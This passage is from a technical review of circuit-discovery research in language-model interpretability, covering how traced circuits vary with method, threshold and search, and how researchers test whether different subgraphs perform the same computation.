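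Li and Subramani also tested the components that appeared in one task's circuit but not another's, this time requiring a component to appear on every prompt. These components were clearly specific only for addition, where ablating them removed 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads mainly attended to the start of the prompt, which suggests a general role rather than a task-specific one.

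The choice of tracing method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. This makes it hard to name the components responsible for a task, because another reasonable method would give a largely different list.

### Different edges, same computation

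If two searches return different subgraphs, the network may be using two mechanisms, or the searches may have found two versions of the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests these explanations on a simple copying task. When the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition with mixed frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

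The circuits for different frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped internal activations between bands, the computation still worked. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Repeating the search within one band also produced different edges, which means that much of the apparent specialisation came from the search itself.

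To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. The tests did not look at separate token positions or at features within a component, so specialisation could still exist there.

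The study used patching, so gradient methods aren't the only ones that return unstable edges. According to the study, researchers can miss this instability because many keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges. This added many edges that the search had rejected, which raised the accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

Together with Li and Subramani's results, this makes overlap a poor guide to whether two subgraphs perform the same computation. Circuits can share most of their components even when their tasks are unrelated, or differ in many edges while performing the same computation. Comparing what the subgraphs do, for example by running each one on the other's prompts, is more informative.

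### Circuit size depends on the threshold

The size of a circuit might still be informative about the network, even if its exact edges are not. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests whether cleaner internal features lead to smaller circuits. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 small on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which makes small changes to the token embeddings chosen to make prediction harder. Both models still got more than 99% of IOI prompts right.

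A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the adversarially trained model's activations slightly more accurately, and 26% fewer features were active at the relevant positions on IOI. Elimadi then ranked the edges with EAP-IG and counted how many each model needed to reach a given faithfulness:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
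| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with ordinary training has the smaller circuit at the 70% threshold, but at 95% it needs about half of all the edges in the network, eight times as many as the model with adversarial training. Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes, so ties between the models may hide differences. The advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% also appeared with other training strengths and with a second collection of text.

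The counts show how many edges EAP-IG needs to form a faithful circuit. Elimadi interprets them as the size of the smallest faithful circuit, but a method that ranks some important edges too low has to include many unimportant ones before it reaches them. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its embeddings, which may also make its gradients a better guide to larger changes. EAP-IG would then include fewer unimportant edges for the adversarially trained model, even if the two models' mechanisms were the same size. Repeating the comparison with patching scores would help separate these explanations.

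### Equally faithful subgraphs

Better search methods would not necessarily find a single circuit. Suppose components A, B, C and D each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The network gives the right answer if three conditions hold: A or B is active, B or C is active, and C or D is active. Three pairs are each sufficient: A and C, B and C, or B and D. All three are the same size and perfectly faithful, but no component belongs to all of them.

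Larger versions of this example also show why finding the smallest circuit is hard. It means choosing the fewest components that include at least one from every listed pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A small network can check each pair, since $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$ equals 1 exactly when A or B is active. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore also solve vertex cover. Trying every subgraph is infeasible, because GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ subgraphs with 1,000 edges. The hardness result applies to the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Gradient methods avoid the search by ranking edges, but they can't guarantee that the resulting circuit is the smallest.

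Trained networks can also have more than one subgraph that reproduces their behavior. In seven of the ten InterpBench networks that Geng and colleagues tested, EAP-IG returned 25 to 30 distinct subgraphs of the same size that averaged 100% agreement with the full network. These subgraphs may share a core set of edges, though. Geng and colleagues set the subgraph size by counting every outgoing edge of each component in the known circuit, including edges that may not matter. Once a subgraph contains the necessary edges, almost any others can fill the remaining places.

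The subgraph with the best faithfulness score may not be the one that best reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large subgraphs from EAP-IG on four tasks in pretrained models. In 24.4% of pairs, the subgraph that better matched the full model's output probabilities agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. The average difference was only 1.1 percentage points, so most of these reversals were between subgraphs of almost equal quality. Other ablations led to much worse choices. When Geng and colleagues randomly edited the published Greater-Than circuit and scored the results with zero ablation, the worse subgraph got the better score in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

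They attribute the reversals to the replaced activations, which change the conditions under which the remaining components work. In 100 selected cases, they restored some of the original activations outside both subgraphs, and in 96 of them this reversed the wrong preference on new prompts as well. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, so the result shows that the surrounding activations can determine which subgraph looks better, but not how often a typical change would do so. Their test of agreement also replaces activations outside the subgraph, so it can't show which subgraph is closer to the mechanism in the intact network.

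### Identifying a circuit by its edges or its function

One response to these findings is that the evidence doesn't support identifying "the IOI circuit" with a particular set of edges. That claim implies that the network uses these edges and not others, but a different sample, method or threshold often gives another set that works just as well. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating a traced subgraph as a statistical estimate and reporting how much it varies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most repeated searches.

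Alternatively, researchers could identify a circuit by what it computes, and treat subgraphs that do the same computation as versions of one circuit. This fits the copying results well. But "the same computation" has to mean more than matching answers, since two different algorithms can give the same answer to every prompt.

Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a stricter test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the two models can't be told apart and near 0 if they can.

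On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different IOI circuits in the two families. The test also worked on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On average, different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with counting-based ones. However, the method needs a circuit to start from. For IOI, Sun and Toneva changed components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit, so an error in those studies would affect the result.

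Identifying circuits by function also loses information about location, which matters for interventions. In the four-component example, A and C are a sufficient circuit, but ablating both leaves B and D, which still produce the answer. Someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to know about B and D as well. The functional view works better for claims about how a network solves a task, provided that researchers test whether the subgraphs are interchangeable. Claims about which parts to remove or edit depend on the exact components, and current tracing methods often disagree about them.

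All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Tests with known circuits use the smallest networks, such as InterpBench's IOI model, which has six layers with four heads each. Méloux and colleagues tested models of up to about 1 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* up to 1.4 billion, Sun and Toneva up to about 2.9 billion, and Li and Subramani up to 4 billion. The largest model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 8 billion parameters. The benchmark can measure faithfulness for that model but has no known circuit to compare with.
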